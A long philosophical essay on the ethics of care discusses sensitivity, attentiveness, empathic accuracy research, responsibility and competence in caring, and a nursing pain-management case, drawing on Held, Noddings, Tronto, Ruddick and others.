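Held's complaint that virtue ethicists look first at individuals also applies here. She directs it at another philosopher, Howard Curzer, who says that caring people are disposed to make and maintain the right relationships in the right way. Held replies that people find themselves in most of their early relationships rather than making them, and may later have to repair or leave them. She also thinks some faults are easier to see in a relationship than in one person's character. For example, a mother who sacrifices everything may seem merely too giving until one looks at her children, who either avoid their obligations to her or expect everyone to defer to them.

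This objection is weaker against Halwani. He denies that relations are more basic than people, since a relation needs people to form it, but he expects a virtuous person to keep assessing whether a friendship or marriage is itself good. He does not explain how two people who both pass his test could still be bad for each other.

Sander-Staudt (2006) gives the most direct assessment of this merger in *The Unhappy Marriage of Care Ethics and Virtue Ethics*. She finds Halwani closer than Slote to most care ethicists because he counts results as well as motives. She would want any virtue ethics that includes care to do the same, and to apply to both individuals and institutions and to both private and public relations. She would also want its defenders to confront the long history of praising women for work that kept them subordinate.

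Even then, Sander-Staudt would keep the ethics of care separate. People have tended to credit men with caring about others while expecting women to do the work of caring for them, and requiring success as well as good motives does not correct this. Suppose a rich man hires excellent nurses for his father. He has the motive, and he reliably gets his father looked after, but he has never washed him or sat up with him. Some people's idea of a flourishing life leaves out dirty and tedious work, which others then do for them. Sander-Staudt also worries that talk of ideal virtue places unrealistic expectations on carers who are already short of time.

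She grants that virtue ethicists can address such points, so her case for separation rests mostly on what each theory will emphasize. She recommends that the two work together without one absorbing the other. Her point about who does the work matters more here, because it gives a reason for Held's demand that a caring person exercise the ability, rather than just have it or pay someone else to use theirs.

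### People who have to ask

Some people read others' feelings poorly and know it, so they ask, remember the answers and act on them. If sensitivity means picking up moods from a face or a tone of voice, Held's account seems to imply that these people aren't caring. That would be unfair, because they may try harder than anyone to care well.

Philosophers have debated whether good intentions are enough to make a caring person mainly through the example of autism. Driver reports an argument by Jeanette Kennett that autistic people can be deeply concerned for others while having great difficulty discerning others' interests. Driver agrees, and distinguishes two things that people call empathy, the skill of putting oneself in another's position, which a successful swindler has, and the catching of another person's feelings. She thinks that autistic people have difficulty getting the information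 they need to help effectively, and do not seem to catch feelings, but that "they still care".

Slote had earlier suspected that the people in Kennett's examples mostly wanted to fit in. In *Reply to Noddings, Cottingham, Driver, and Baier*, Slote (2010) is more careful and distinguishes skill at picking up cues from the capacity for empathy. A blind person misses many cues, but nobody thinks blindness makes people less empathic. If parents explain to an autistic child that he has hurt another child, and he then feels bad about it, he has learned from the explanation what he would otherwise have learned from cues. Slote says this may well happen but cites no studies of it. Both he and Driver generalise about autistic people more freely than their evidence allows. But the argument about care depends only on there being one person, autistic or not, who reads feelings badly, wants to help and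 asks.

Held's account can include a carer who has to ask how someone feels. She says that one carer may know by intuition that someone is in distress, while another has to draw it out by talking, and she describes both as "trying to exercise sensitivity". This wording is too weak, because people can try to be sensitive and fail, just as they can try to swim without being able to. The carer who asks has to actually find out how the person feels. Sensitivity is therefore better defined as the ability to tell what another person is feeling, thinking and wanting, by whatever means.

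Held is unsure whether some other ability could make up for a lack of sensitivity, but she suspects that anything that seemed to do so would really be contributing to sensitivity by another route. This makes her requirement weaker, since she can no longer insist on intuition or on feeling what others feel, but it doesn't make it empty. Although no caring person could lack sensitivity if every method that works counts as sensitivity, a carer must still somehow find out what the other person needs, and people can fail at that. The son fails because he never asks. A woman who asks, hears "I'm fine" and believes it every time also fails, as does a man who gets a full answer but cannot connect it with anything he might do.

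Asking also works best with an adult who can and will answer. It is of little use with a child who is too ashamed to speak, and useless with an infant. A man who depends on asking may be a caring husband but a poor carer for a newborn until he learns to read other signs. Asking also makes work for the person being cared for, and a grieving woman may not want to explain every evening what she needs. Held allows that someone can accept another person's insensitivity and still keep up a caring relation, but she says this only works around the deficiency. That seems too harsh on a husband who asks well, but about right for one who has never thought of asking.

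### Four conditions and their opponents

These arguments support a four-part condition. A caring person has a caring motive. They have enough ability, in ordinary circumstances, to find out what the cared-for needs and to help. They use that ability when the occasion arises. And they can keep up a caring relation with someone willing to take part.

Those who define care as meeting needs will leave out the motive, though they can still say that care is worse without it. Slote will leave out the ability. He expects the motive to produce it, and thinks the carer deserves no less credit when it doesn't. Driver would also say that someone can care without the ability, but she means caring about others, and Held's insensitive adult may care about others as much as anyone does.

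Few people openly deny that a caring person must exercise the ability to care. A virtue ethicist who thinks of care as a settled state of character might say that a shipwrecked nurse with nobody to look after is still a caring person. This is consistent with the requirement, which applies only "when there is occasion to" care. The rich man with the hired nurses is not exempt, because he has an occasion every day.

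The relation is the most disputed of the four parts. Slote leaves it out of his definition, and Bubeck thinks a stranger paid from public funds can give care without any close bond. Halwani and Noddings both require more than the capacity for a relation. He thinks people care for particular others with whom they already have one, and she holds that caring must be completed in the cared-for. A hard case for Held is a night nurse who meets a patient once, works out that he is in pain, treats him kindly and never sees him again. Held can include her, because she recognises weaker caring relations between people who hardly know each other. But the weaker the required relation, the less this part adds to the other three.

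## Noticing what another person needs

A carer with the right motive still has to find out that something is wrong. This takes attentiveness, the ability and readiness to notice that someone has a need. Working out what the need is takes sensitivity, and people can have either ability without the other. Nursing home staff may be good at reading faces but miss that a resident has stopped speaking, because they have a schedule to keep and don't look at her for long. A son who visits his mother every day after her stroke may see that something is wrong but be unable to tell what she needs.

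### Engrossment and attentive love

In a passage that Aiken reprints in *Feminist Ethics*, Noddings describes how a mother notices what a crying infant needs. The mother hears the cry and feels that something is wrong before she knows what it is. She does not ask herself how she would feel if she were wet to the ribs. She talks to the child as she approaches, and usually comforts first and analyses later. While she looks for the cause, she keeps pausing to take in more. She may ask "Do you have a pain?" The infant cannot answer, but asking makes her go quiet and watch for a knee drawn up or a fist going to the mouth.

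Noddings uses "engrossment" to mean receiving another person's feeling, so that it becomes partly and temporarily the carer's own. She contrasts this with a dictionary definition of empathy as projecting one's personality into someone else. Engrossment doesn't require earlier affection. Noddings imagines having lunch with a colleague she has little respect for, who begins to talk, clearly and without defences, about how he was treated in the wartime navy. She feels what he says he felt. Her opinion of his work stays the same, but she is now prepared to care for him.

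A carer who is engrossed in another person still has to think. At some point she has to turn what she has taken in about that person into a problem she can solve. Noddings approves of this as long as the carer keeps returning her attention to the person. Otherwise she will end up caring about the problem instead. For example, a daughter who has spent a month comparing care homes for her father may not notice that he has stopped sleeping.

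Noddings says that her whole account depends on explaining how the mother can know that she has received the infant's feeling and not made it up. Her answer is that receiving a feeling is not a claim to knowledge. She compares it to a pain in the mouth. Someone who complains of toothache may later decide that it was neuralgia, but she was certainly in pain. This comparison shows only that the mother cannot be wrong about her own alarm, and the infant may not feel anything like it. Noddings does allow for mistakes in moving from the feeling to an assessment of it. Engrossment is therefore a good reason for the mother to check on the infant, but she still has to verify what she thinks the infant feels.

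Ruddick calls the corresponding ability in mothers "attentive love", an idea she took from the philosophers Simone Weil and Iris Murdoch. Weil wrote that loving one's neighbour means being able to ask him, "What are you going through?" According to Ploughshares' *Simone Weil's Practice of Attention*, she saw attention as open waiting rather than muscular effort, and believed people could practise it even on geometry homework. Braune (2023) argues in *From Inattentiveness Towards Moral Failures* that Weil's ideas were fundamental for Murdoch. In *Attention*, Panizza describes attention in Murdoch's sense as both an attitude and an activity, directed at discovering the truth.

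Murdoch's example, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), is a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him. She finds her daughter-in-law common and juvenile, but treats her so well that nobody could tell. She suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, so she looks again, and gradually comes to see the young woman as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. Ruddick applied this kind of looking to mothers, who have to see their child as the child is, despite their own hopes and fears.

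Noddings describes a kind of attention that can arise spontaneously over lunch, whereas Ruddick and Murdoch describe a discipline that someone may need to keep up for years. The discipline guards better against self-deception, but a kinder view of someone may still be a less accurate one. Murdoch admits that some people would say the mother-in-law in her example is deluding herself.

### When failing to notice is a fault

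Tronto treats inattention as a moral failing and asks when ignorance counts as inattention. She needs some way to distinguish the two because nobody can notice everything.

One common view is that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier choice. A father who switches off his phone so that his daughter's school cannot disturb him is at fault when he misses the call to say she is ill. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that this view relies on too narrow an idea of control, and that control can also lie in a person's capacities. Suppose the father is instead reading on the sofa while his daughter, next to him, grows flushed and silent. He never decided not to look, so there may be no earlier choice to blame. But he had the capacity to notice that she was ill, because he knows what a fever looks like and had only to turn his head.

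Rudy's view fits Tronto's concern better, since most inattention is not chosen. However, ability and opportunity do not fully determine how much people ought to notice. Their responsibility for the other person also matters. A stranger sitting opposite the girl on a train could see the flush just as well, but we would blame the stranger much less. People's own condition matters too. Tronto points out that people must attend to their own needs before they can recognise anyone else's, so when a carer has not slept for three nights, some of the blame for what she misses may belong to those who left her to manage alone.

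### Four ways of finding out

Suppose a woman visits her elderly father and finds that he has hardly touched his lunch. She may pick up his low mood and begin to feel low herself. She may imagine herself in his place and decide that if she were eighty-four and eating alone, she would want company. She may notice that he has eaten the soft bread but left the meat, and that his dentures are in a glass by the sink, and infer that his mouth hurts. Or she may ask him what is wrong.

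People often combine these methods, and they call any of the first three "empathy", which makes many claims about empathy hard to assess. By feeling with her father, she quickly learns that something is wrong, but not what. She can infer what is wrong, but only because she knows something about dentures. Asking him works only if he is willing and able to answer.

Imagining yourself in another person's place can mislead you when your tastes differ, which the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls the Cherry Pie Problem (*Imagining Yourself in Another's Shoes versus Extending Your Concern*, 2025). If you love cherry pie and your friend loathes it, planning his party by asking what you would want in his place will lead you to serve the wrong dessert. You could imagine having his tastes too, but you would need to know them first, and then you could serve the chocolate cake he likes without imagining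 anything. You would also have to guess which of your other traits to change. In extreme cases there may be no right answer. To choose a treat for a prize-winning show poodle, it is easier to find out what such dogs like than to work out what you would want if you were one.

Schwitzgebel compares this method with one he finds in the ancient Chinese philosopher Mengzi. People already care about those close to them, without reasoning their way to it, and they can extend that concern to others who are similar in relevant ways. The thought changes from "if I were that child, I would want this" to "I want this for my daughter, so I want it for that child". Schwitzgebel is mainly interested in how people come to care about more people, but extending concern in this way also leads them to guess what others need. Someone whose four-year-old sister loves a particular game may expect other four-year-olds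 to love it. Such guesses are risky, as he says, though a four-year-old is usually a better guide to another four-year-old than an adult is.

### How well people read one another

The psychologist William Ickes devised the best-known test of "empathic accuracy", his term for how accurately people infer each other's thoughts. Hodges, Kezer and colleagues (2024) describe the procedure in *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*. Researchers film someone in conversation. That person then watches the film and reports what they were thinking or feeling at particular moments. A second person, either the conversation partner or a stranger, watches the same film and guesses what the first was thinking at each of those moments. Independent coders award points for how close each guess is to the report, and the second person's score is the percentage of possible points.

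Scores for empathic accuracy are low. Ickes told Bye (2011), in *What Are The Evolutionary Reasons For Not Having 100% Empathy?*, that people who know only the general theme of a conversation score about 5 per cent. Strangers who have just met average about 20 per cent and close friends about 30, and married couples score similarly to friends. Friends do better than strangers mainly because they know more about each other's lives. *Empathic accuracy and cognitions during conflict*, by Hinnekens, Sillars and colleagues, gives a ceiling of 30 to 35 per cent for the average married couple and cites other studies of couples that found only about 20.

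Hinnekens and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that partners are wrong 65 to 80 per cent of the time. The coders give partial credit for near misses, so the score is not a count of right and wrong answers. The test also includes passing thoughts, such as what to have for dinner, that nobody could be expected to guess. A husband who scores 30 per cent may still notice nearly every time his wife is upset.

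Living together longer does not seem to help much. Thomas, Fletcher and Lange (1997), in *On-line empathic accuracy in marital interaction*, had 74 married couples watch recordings of themselves discussing a problem, and those married for less time judged each other's thoughts and feelings more accurately. Other differences between the couples might explain this, but the result counts against the assumption that years of practice are enough.

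In tests of how well people read others, words matter more than body language. *It Is Hard to Read Minds without Words* (Hodges and Kezer, 2021) describes an experiment in which some participants got sound and picture, some got only the sound, and some got the picture with the speech made unintelligible. Those with only the sound did about as well as those with both, and those who couldn't make out the words did clearly worse. In another experiment, people who had only a written transcript did better than those who watched a silent film. A carer who wants to know how someone is feeling should probably listen first, at least when the person can speak.

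### Imagining compared with asking

In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) tested whether trying to see things from another person's point of view makes people more accurate. They described some of their tests to 336 people beforehand, and about two-thirds predicted that it would.

In the first fifteen experiments, participants judged strangers from pictures or videos. They named emotions from faces or postures, picked out fake smiles and tried to detect lies. Participants told to take the other person's perspective tried harder and took longer than those who weren't, but they were slightly less accurate overall, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Few of the experiments showed a clear drop, and one showed an improvement, so the instruction may not really reduce accuracy, but there was no sign that it generally helped. In the next nine experiments, most participants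 predicted the tastes or opinions of a romantic partner or of someone they had just met. The instruction again made them slightly less accurate on one measure and made no reliable difference on two others.

The last experiment also tested asking the other person. One member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

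| How the predictor prepared | Exactly right, out of 20 | How many they thought they got right |
|---|---|---|
| Any way they liked | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined a day as the partner | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups, with different halves) | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Those who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half. Predictors were also far too confident whatever they did, and their confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. This matters for caring because carers who feel sure they understand have little reason to ask.

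People can unsurprisingly predict an answer they have just heard, although they still had to turn a spoken opinion into a number. The comparison also put imagination at a disadvantage, since picturing a partner's day tells you little about whether they would like to spend a year in London or Paris. The earlier experiments are better evidence about imagination because their instructions fitted the task. Even so, they show only that telling people to imagine adds nothing to whatever they already do, and some of those who got no such instruction were probably imagining anyway.

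Epley and Eyal's later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, recommends getting the other person's perspective as the most widely effective way to understand them more accurately. In care, asking may not be enough. The opinions about holidays in the experiment were easy to report and nobody had a reason to hide them, but the father with sore gums may say he isn't hungry because he doesn't want to be a nuisance. His daughter should ask him, but she should also look at what he has left on his plate.

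Reading other people's thoughts and feelings accurately does not make someone kind. Hodges and colleagues argue that the word "empathic" has misled researchers into expecting people who are good at this to be helpful, when they can also use the skill to exploit others. Hittner and Haase (2021) report that a 2017 meta-analysis found a small positive average link between partners' empathic accuracy and their satisfaction with the relationship, though individual results ranged from negative to positive.

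### Projection

A carer who projects offers what she would want, and when that fails she is likely to offer more of the same. The psychologist Daniel Batson gives an example, quoted on The Virtue Blog. A friend's partner has just left him, and you remember when the same thing happened to you. You may become so absorbed in your own break-up that you miss his pain. If you recovered quickly, you may even lose patience with him when he doesn't.

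Projection sometimes helps people predict what someone else wants. Eyal and colleagues cite research in which spouses would have predicted each other's preferences better if each had assumed that the other agreed with them. Spouses tend to be alike, so this is a reasonable assumption. Carers and the people they look after often differ in age, health and how much they can do for themselves, so the assumption is much less reliable for them.

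Couples also misread each other in their own favour. Hinnekens and colleagues asked partners to report their thoughts after an argument, and found that people tended to see their own part as constructive and their partner's as evasive or hostile. In one example, a woman was thinking that her partner was exaggerating again, while he supposed she was thinking that they had not got to the heart of the matter.

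People may sometimes prefer not to know what another person thinks or needs. Hodges and colleagues describe an experiment in which couples discussed how attractive they found other people. When the discussion threatened a couple's relationship, the partners became less accurate at reading each other. Similarly, a carer might fail to see that a parent can no longer live alone, because they would then have to act.

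### Being flooded

Feeling with someone can also go too far. A father whose child has cut her hand may be so upset by the blood that his attention moves from her distress to his own, and he has to leave the room or cries until she starts comforting him.

In experiments in the 1980s, Batson and his colleagues had students watch a woman who was apparently receiving electric shocks, then offered to let them take her place. Students who mostly felt upset tended to leave if leaving was easy, while those who mostly felt sympathy for her tended to help even then. Both groups had noticed that she was suffering, but the upset students could relieve their own distress by leaving.

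Noddings describes how caring can gradually turn into "cares and burdens", so that the carer becomes the object of her own concern. She advises the carer to admit this and give herself some sympathy, since the mood may pass. Held adds that too much empathy can lead people to deny themselves wrongly, and that benevolent concern can turn into domination. Schwitzgebel thinks people can also apply Mengzi's method to themselves, which makes it useful here. A woman who would want her sister to take a holiday from nursing their mother can conclude that she deserves one too.

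### Seeing only familiar kinds of people

Mengzi told the story of King Xuan, who could not bear to see a frightened ox being led to sacrifice and ordered his servants to replace it with a sheep, which he had not seen. The same king had invaded a neighbouring state and killed people who welcomed him with food. His compassion was real, but he felt it only for the animal in front of him. A ward sister might likewise respond at once to patients who remind her of her own family but be slow to notice pain in others.

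Mengzi advised the king to extend his concern to relevantly similar cases. Schwitzgebel offers some evidence that such appeals work. He and his colleagues showed people one of ninety arguments for giving to charity, then let them donate from a possible $10 bonus. Donations averaged $3.86 for six arguments that appealed to this kind of extension and $3.38 for the rest. Eight arguments that used perspective-taking or similar thought experiments did no better than the others. However, the team identified the six only after seeing the results, and the study measured donations rather than whether people noticed a need.

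Relying on stereotypes to understand an unfamiliar person is risky, but it does not always mislead. Hodges and Kezer showed 326 white American students filmed interviews with nine men from the Middle East and asked them to infer the men's thoughts. Students who relied on stereotypes did better, contrary to the researchers' expectations, perhaps because the stereotypes were less negative than the researchers had assumed. Students whose guesses stayed close to what the men were saying also did better. A generalisation can therefore be a useful first guess about a stranger, as long as the carer is ready to drop it when the stranger says something different.

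Misreading between unfamiliar people can also be mutual. In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, named this the "double empathy problem". Psychologists had usually attributed misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people to a deficit in the autistic person. Milton argued that the two experience the world differently, so each has trouble understanding the other. Non-autistic people rarely notice their own difficulty because they encounter it only occasionally, while autistic people face it every day.

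The evidence is mixed on whether autistic and non-autistic people understand members of their own group better than they understand each other. In a 2016 study, Rosanna Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to move two triangles to express states such as mocking or coaxing. They reported that non-autistic viewers were worse at reading the animations autistic people had made. In 2020, Catherine Crompton and colleagues had people pass a story along a chain, and it lost more detail in chains that mixed autistic and non-autistic people than in chains of either group alone. But when Crompton's team repeated the exercise with 311 people, in a study published in 2025, the mixed chains did as well as the others.

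So mixed groups do not always communicate worse, at least when repeating a story. Edey's result supports the part of Milton's claim that matters most for care, which is that non-autistic people can be the ones who misread. A nurse who sees no pain in an autistic patient's face may think he is comfortable because she doesn't know how he shows pain. She could ask him or someone who knows him well.

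## Taking responsibility and giving competent help

After a nurse works out that a patient is in pain, someone still has to accept the job of getting the pain treated, which in Tronto's scheme takes responsibility, and someone has to treat it properly, which takes competence.

### Responsibility and obligation

Political theorists usually discuss what people owe one another in terms of obligations, the strongest of which come from promises. Tronto thinks this is too narrow. After the 1992 riots in South Central Los Angeles, for example, someone asking whether other Americans had an obligation to help rebuild the area would look for a formal tie, such as an agreement or a stated duty, and might conclude that they owed nothing. If the question were whether other Americans had a responsibility to help, that person would also consider whether government policy or a lack of jobs had helped cause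 the violence.

On Tronto's account, responsibility can arise in several ways. People may have helped to create the need, as parents do by having a child, or they may be related to the person in need. They may also see that nobody else will meet the need, like the Europeans who tried to rescue Jews from the Nazis because they felt that being human was reason enough. Tronto adds that people take responsibility only if they think they can do something. Those who believe that thieves will steal any food sent to a famine may pity the hungry, but they will not take responsibility for helping them. This makes pessimism a convenient excuse, so a responsible person should at least find out whether the food gets through.

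Tronto also argues that people should start by asking how they can best meet their caring responsibilities, rather than what, if anything, they owe to others. Edwards (2009) explains the difference in *Three versions of an ethics of care*. People who think in terms of obligation first learn that someone is in trouble, then work out whether they have a duty to help. For people who think as Tronto recommends, becoming aware of the trouble already includes being disposed to help.

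This leaves it unclear who should do what. Suppose three grown children all know that their father can no longer do his own shopping. None of them has promised to do it, and each assumes that another will. Tronto's account doesn't settle which of them should go, since all three are equally his children. *Rethinking Care Theory* (2005) complains more generally that care theorists had not fully worked out why people have a moral obligation to care. *The Duty to Care* bases its answer on Kant's duty of beneficence. Since all people depend on one another, all have a duty to care for others' fundamental needs. It would follow that the three children must do something, but not which of them should do the shopping. A promise from one of them would settle that. Tronto seems right that people often have reason to help before anyone has promised anything, but they still need promises, rotas and job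 descriptions to make sure that the help arrives.

### Why competence is a moral requirement

Tronto imagines an underfunded school that orders a teacher who knows no mathematics to teach it. He does his best, but the children still learn no mathematics. It seems harsh to criticise him for a shortage he did not cause, but if everyone excuses him because he tried, the officials who gave him the job can say they have taken care of the problem. Tronto makes competence a moral requirement to prevent this. Without it, anyone could claim to care by accepting a task, or by assigning it to someone else, and then leave the need unmet. She accepts that this brings her close to consequentialism, the view that results determine whether an act is right.

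In this example, the officials are more at fault than the teacher. He is not to blame for knowing no mathematics, but he would be to blame for pretending that the class was learning some. He could tell the parents and the head what is happening. It helps to judge the care by whether it is competent, and to ask separately who is at fault when it falls short. Tronto can then agree with Slote that a father is no worse a carer if a pharmacy sells him contaminated medicine, and still insist that the child did not get the help it needed.

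Lachman (2012), in *Applying the Ethics of Care to Your Nursing Practice*, similarly divides responsibility for competence between nurses and administrators. A patient whose pain relief does not work will not see the nurse as caring, whether the cause is the nurse's ignorance or the hospital's poor protocol. Lachman holds that nurses must keep their knowledge up to date, and that administrators must provide evidence-based protocols and training in pain management.

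Competent help can also require knowledge from outside the helper's own field. In *The caring relation in teaching*, Noddings (2012) argues that a mathematics teacher also needs to know some literature, history, religion and philosophy. Students bring her questions and interests from outside mathematics, and she cannot respond intelligently if she knows only her own subject.

### Taking on another person's goals

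Noddings thinks that a carer who is engrossed in another person is likely to undergo "motivational displacement", in which the carer's energy begins to flow towards the other person's needs and goals. When a student is stuck on a problem, for example, the teacher finds that she wants him to solve it, and she puts her effort into helping him do so.

A teacher employed to teach mathematics faces a harder case when a student tells her that he hates school, and mathematics most of all. Noddings wants her to set the syllabus aside for a while and talk with him about other things until he trusts her. He may then agree to work at the subject, or they may decide together that he can reasonably choose another path. But other students in the room are ready for the lesson, and Noddings admits that this is always difficult.

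Another teacher might decide what her students need, work hard to provide it, and tell them they will thank her some day. Noddings thinks such efforts often misfire because the teacher acts on needs she assumes her students have, without listening to the needs they express.

A carer can take on someone's goals without approving of all of them. In *caring in education*, Noddings says that a carer may try to lead the person she cares for towards better values, as long as she takes account of that person's actual feelings and desires.

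The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik also describes care as helping another pursue their own goals. In *The Gardener and the Carpenter* (2016), she contrasts parents who try to shape a child into a particular kind of adult, as a carpenter makes a chair, with parents who provide a safe, rich setting in which children can turn out in ways nobody planned. A father who pays for piano lessons only because he always wanted a pianist in the family is pursuing his own goal. This account is incomplete for people who have few goals yet or whose goals would harm them. An infant wants milk and company, but the carer also has to help the infant become able to want other things.

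### When refusing is caring

A carer can take someone's goals seriously without approving of them, so she can refuse a request and still be caring. She may lack the means to help. Noddings (2005) adds that it may not be her place to meet the need, or that she may judge the need harmful or immoral. Noddings says she should try to respond in a way that maintains the caring relation, whatever her reason for refusing. Someone who fires an incompetent teacher or fails a lazy student may be right to do so, but must then think about how to help the person who feels hurt.

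Suppose a boy asks his older sister to write his history essay the night before it is due. She could refuse and go to bed, or she could refuse, tell him why, and sit up with him while he writes it. The second refusal is more caring because she responds to his panic as well as to his request. If she is too tired to sit up, she would treat him better by saying so than by pretending that going to bed was for his own good.

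Noddings's advice does not apply to abuse, so a woman whose violent husband begs her to come home may refuse and never speak to him again.

### Ruddick's three demands

In Ruddick's account of mothering, a mother tries to keep her child alive, help the child grow, and make the child acceptable to others. The child needs the first two, but because the third is a demand from the mother's social group, the child may not share that goal, and it can conflict with the others.

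*Constructing Maternal Thinking*, a review of Ruddick's book, mentions a child in training to be a Mafia avenger. Suppose he is twelve, a rival has shot his uncle, and the men of the family expect him to learn to use a gun. If his mother lets them teach him, everyone he knows will respect him, but there is a good chance he will die young. If she forbids it and they stay, the men may despise him or train him anyway. If she sends him to a cousin in another city, he will probably be safer but will lose his home and his friends.

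The three demands are not ranked in a way that would settle this, but Ruddick does distinguish good maternal practice from degenerate forms. *The Relationship of Care and Power* (Jesenková, 2025) summarises her as saying that one mark of the degenerate forms is accepting the dominant culture's values uncritically. The mother may therefore ask whether her family's idea of an acceptable man deserves her help, and this is a reason to send the boy away. He still needs people who accept him, so she has to think about where else he could belong. She also needs a cousin to send him to and money for the fare. The review points out that for Baloche mothers the struggle to keep a child alive may crowd out growth and training altogether.

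### A patient in pain

Lachman applies Tronto's phases to the case of a hospital patient. Mr Jones, aged 59, has severe abdominal pain and is vomiting material that looks like coffee grounds, often a sign of bleeding in the stomach. He has a long history of alcoholism, has not managed his diabetes, and has lost his left leg below the knee. His wife died four months ago after forty years of marriage, and he began drinking heavily again. At the change of shift, the outgoing nurse reports that he asks for pain medication more often than other patients with his condition.

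The nurse coming on duty could easily hear this as a warning about a man who wants drugs. In the phase of caring about, she chooses to treat his requests as evidence of pain. She has good reason to, based on her own assessment and on having looked after him before, when he often needed more pain relief than usual. She would have failed if she had dismissed what he was telling her because of his drinking.

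She then has to decide whether to do anything about it, a phase called "taking care of". Lachman thinks nurses are clearly responsible for the patients assigned to them, though the limits of that responsibility can be uncertain. If Mr Jones goes to surgery, for instance, his ward nurse should at least make the transfer there and back as supportive as possible. The nurse could have failed at this phase while seeming to do her ordinary work, by recording his pain, giving him the dose on the chart and leaving the problem for the next shift.

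In the care-giving phase, the nurse rings the physician and asks for a larger dose of morphine. The physician hesitates, but the nurse believes the present dose leaves Mr Jones suffering, so she argues his case until the physician agrees to raise it. Lachman regards such conflict as a necessary part of care. Handling it takes knowledge of pain relief and the skill to disagree with someone who has more authority. The nurse would have failed if she had given up at once or argued so clumsily that the physician stopped listening.

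She could also have failed by being wrong about the morphine. Lachman does not explain why the physician hesitated, but the physician may have had good reasons. Too much morphine can slow a patient's breathing dangerously, and increasing pain can mean the illness is getting worse. If the nurse had found Mr Jones drowsy and breathing slowly, refusing him more morphine would have been the caring choice.

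In the care-receiving phase, the nurse goes back to check whether the new dose is working, because a dose can be wrong even when everyone has agreed to it. She would fail here if she never checked, which Lachman says does happen with pain relief. Lachman does not report how Mr Jones responded, so the case is better evidence of how a nurse can get a patient's pain taken seriously than of whether this increase was right.

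### Does Tronto's account add anything to nursing?

Edwards doubts that nurses learn much from such an analysis. He restates Tronto's account as norms, for example that nurses should be responsible for their patients, be sensitive to their needs and give care competently. Nobody in nursing denies these. A philosopher who thinks in terms of duties could accept them all, and so could someone who uses the "four principles" approach of Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. Edwards allows that Tronto's distinction between responsibility and obligation matters more in politics, but a nurse who wondered whether she had any responsibility for her patients would have misunderstood her job.

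He is right that the norms are familiar, but the phases are still useful for finding out where care failed, and so how to fix it. If Mr Jones had lain in pain all night, everyone could agree that the staff had let him down. The ward could use the phases to find out whether nobody had noticed, each nurse had left it to the next, or the physician had refused to change the dose.

Edwards also finds the account too rational. A nurse who sees a frail patient falling out of bed rushes to catch him without first planning what to do. This is a fair description of the nurse, but Tronto separates the phases for analysis and need not claim that people always go through them deliberately. Someone still has to decide afterwards how to stop the patient from falling again.

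### How capable carers go wrong

Carers who take responsibility and know their work can still do harm, for example by taking over the other person's life. Tronto describes a volunteer who brings a hot meal to a woman with limited mobility. The woman would rather feed herself, but the volunteer could do it faster and has another client waiting. Carers in this position, and experts especially, can come to treat their own view of what the person needs as final.

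Tronto's remedy is to give the cared-for a real part in deciding what they need, and to try to end their dependence where possible. Ruddick recommends humility. A mother has to watch for dangers but also accept that she cannot control them all, so that her watching does not become intrusive. Jesenková reports a reading of Ruddick in which good mothering includes equipping the child to avoid some dangers and cope with others. The cared-for can still be wrong about what they need. A patient may want to leave a wound alone when the nurse knows that it needs cleaning, but she can explain the risk and let him choose the time.

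Other critics worry about the carer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that they accuse the ethics of care of being a kind of slave morality. Motivational displacement invites this charge because a woman who always puts her energy into other people's projects may have none left for her own. Tronto accepts that some people sacrifice too much, and thinks the relatively powerless are most likely to. She warns that this is also bad for the cared-for. A nurse who has had no lunch still has to look after her patient, and carers who do not recognise their anger about such things tend to take it out on the people in their care. Tronto wants carers to be able to stand back and ask, "What is going on here?"

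Lachman likewise advises nurses to look after themselves so that they have energy to care for others. This is good advice, but it doesn't fully answer the charge of servility, because it treats the nurse's rest as a means to her patients' welfare, when her needs also count for their own sake. She may also be unable to follow the advice unless someone else can take over. Carers cannot easily secure that help by going on strike. Tronto points out that they would have to withhold care to show their power, which undermines their standing as carers, and that people regard nurses' strikes with a kind of horror.

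Domination is worse than taking over, because the carer's control need not aim at the other person's good. People can use the language of responsibility to justify oppression. Tronto recalls the racist belief of White Americans, before, during and after the Civil War, that African Americans were childlike and needed Whites to "take care of" them.

Jesenková argues that giving carer and cared-for equal power would reduce such abuse but could not guarantee ending it, and that inequality does not always lead to abuse. She puts more trust in responsiveness, which both individuals and institutions have to cultivate. She is right about inequality, since parents have enormous power over infants and many use it well. But responsiveness depends on the stronger person's willingness to listen, which a dominating carer lacks. The person cared for also needs someone outside the relationship to complain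 to and, where possible, a way to leave.

Finally, people can care sincerely and still aim at the wrong thing. Edwards imagines a father who, because he cares about his ten-year-old son, wakes him at five every morning for a punishing fitness programme that ends with a cold bath. Klein (2000) calls cases like this "misguided caring", in which someone intends to benefit another but may do great harm. Edwards also describes a teacher who gives her own daughter a higher mark than she deserves so that she can go to college. This helps the daughter effectively but wrongs any classmate who gets a lower mark for work of the same quality.

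In an interview with Iris Parra Jounou, *Care ethics in theory and practice* (2024), Tronto says that nobody is simply uncaring, because people who seem so may care for the wrong things, such as money or their own ego. She thinks citizens must learn to judge which kinds of care are legitimate. In *Moral Boundaries* she had already argued that care needs a theory of justice to help decide between competing needs. Her critics are therefore right that caring well for someone does not guarantee acting well. Better attention might be enough to correct the father, who has not seen what the regime is doing to his son. The teacher may understand her daughter perfectly, but she is unfair to the other students.

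### Time, money and organisation

Even a skilled carer with good aims needs time and materials. Tronto notes that money does not meet a need until someone does the work of turning it into meals, clean clothes or company. Edwards applies Tronto's story of the mathematics teacher to hospitals, arguing that administrators who give a ward too few nurses have not met their responsibility to its patients, however able those nurses are. He adds that the nurses are also responsible for trying to get the conditions that competent care requires.

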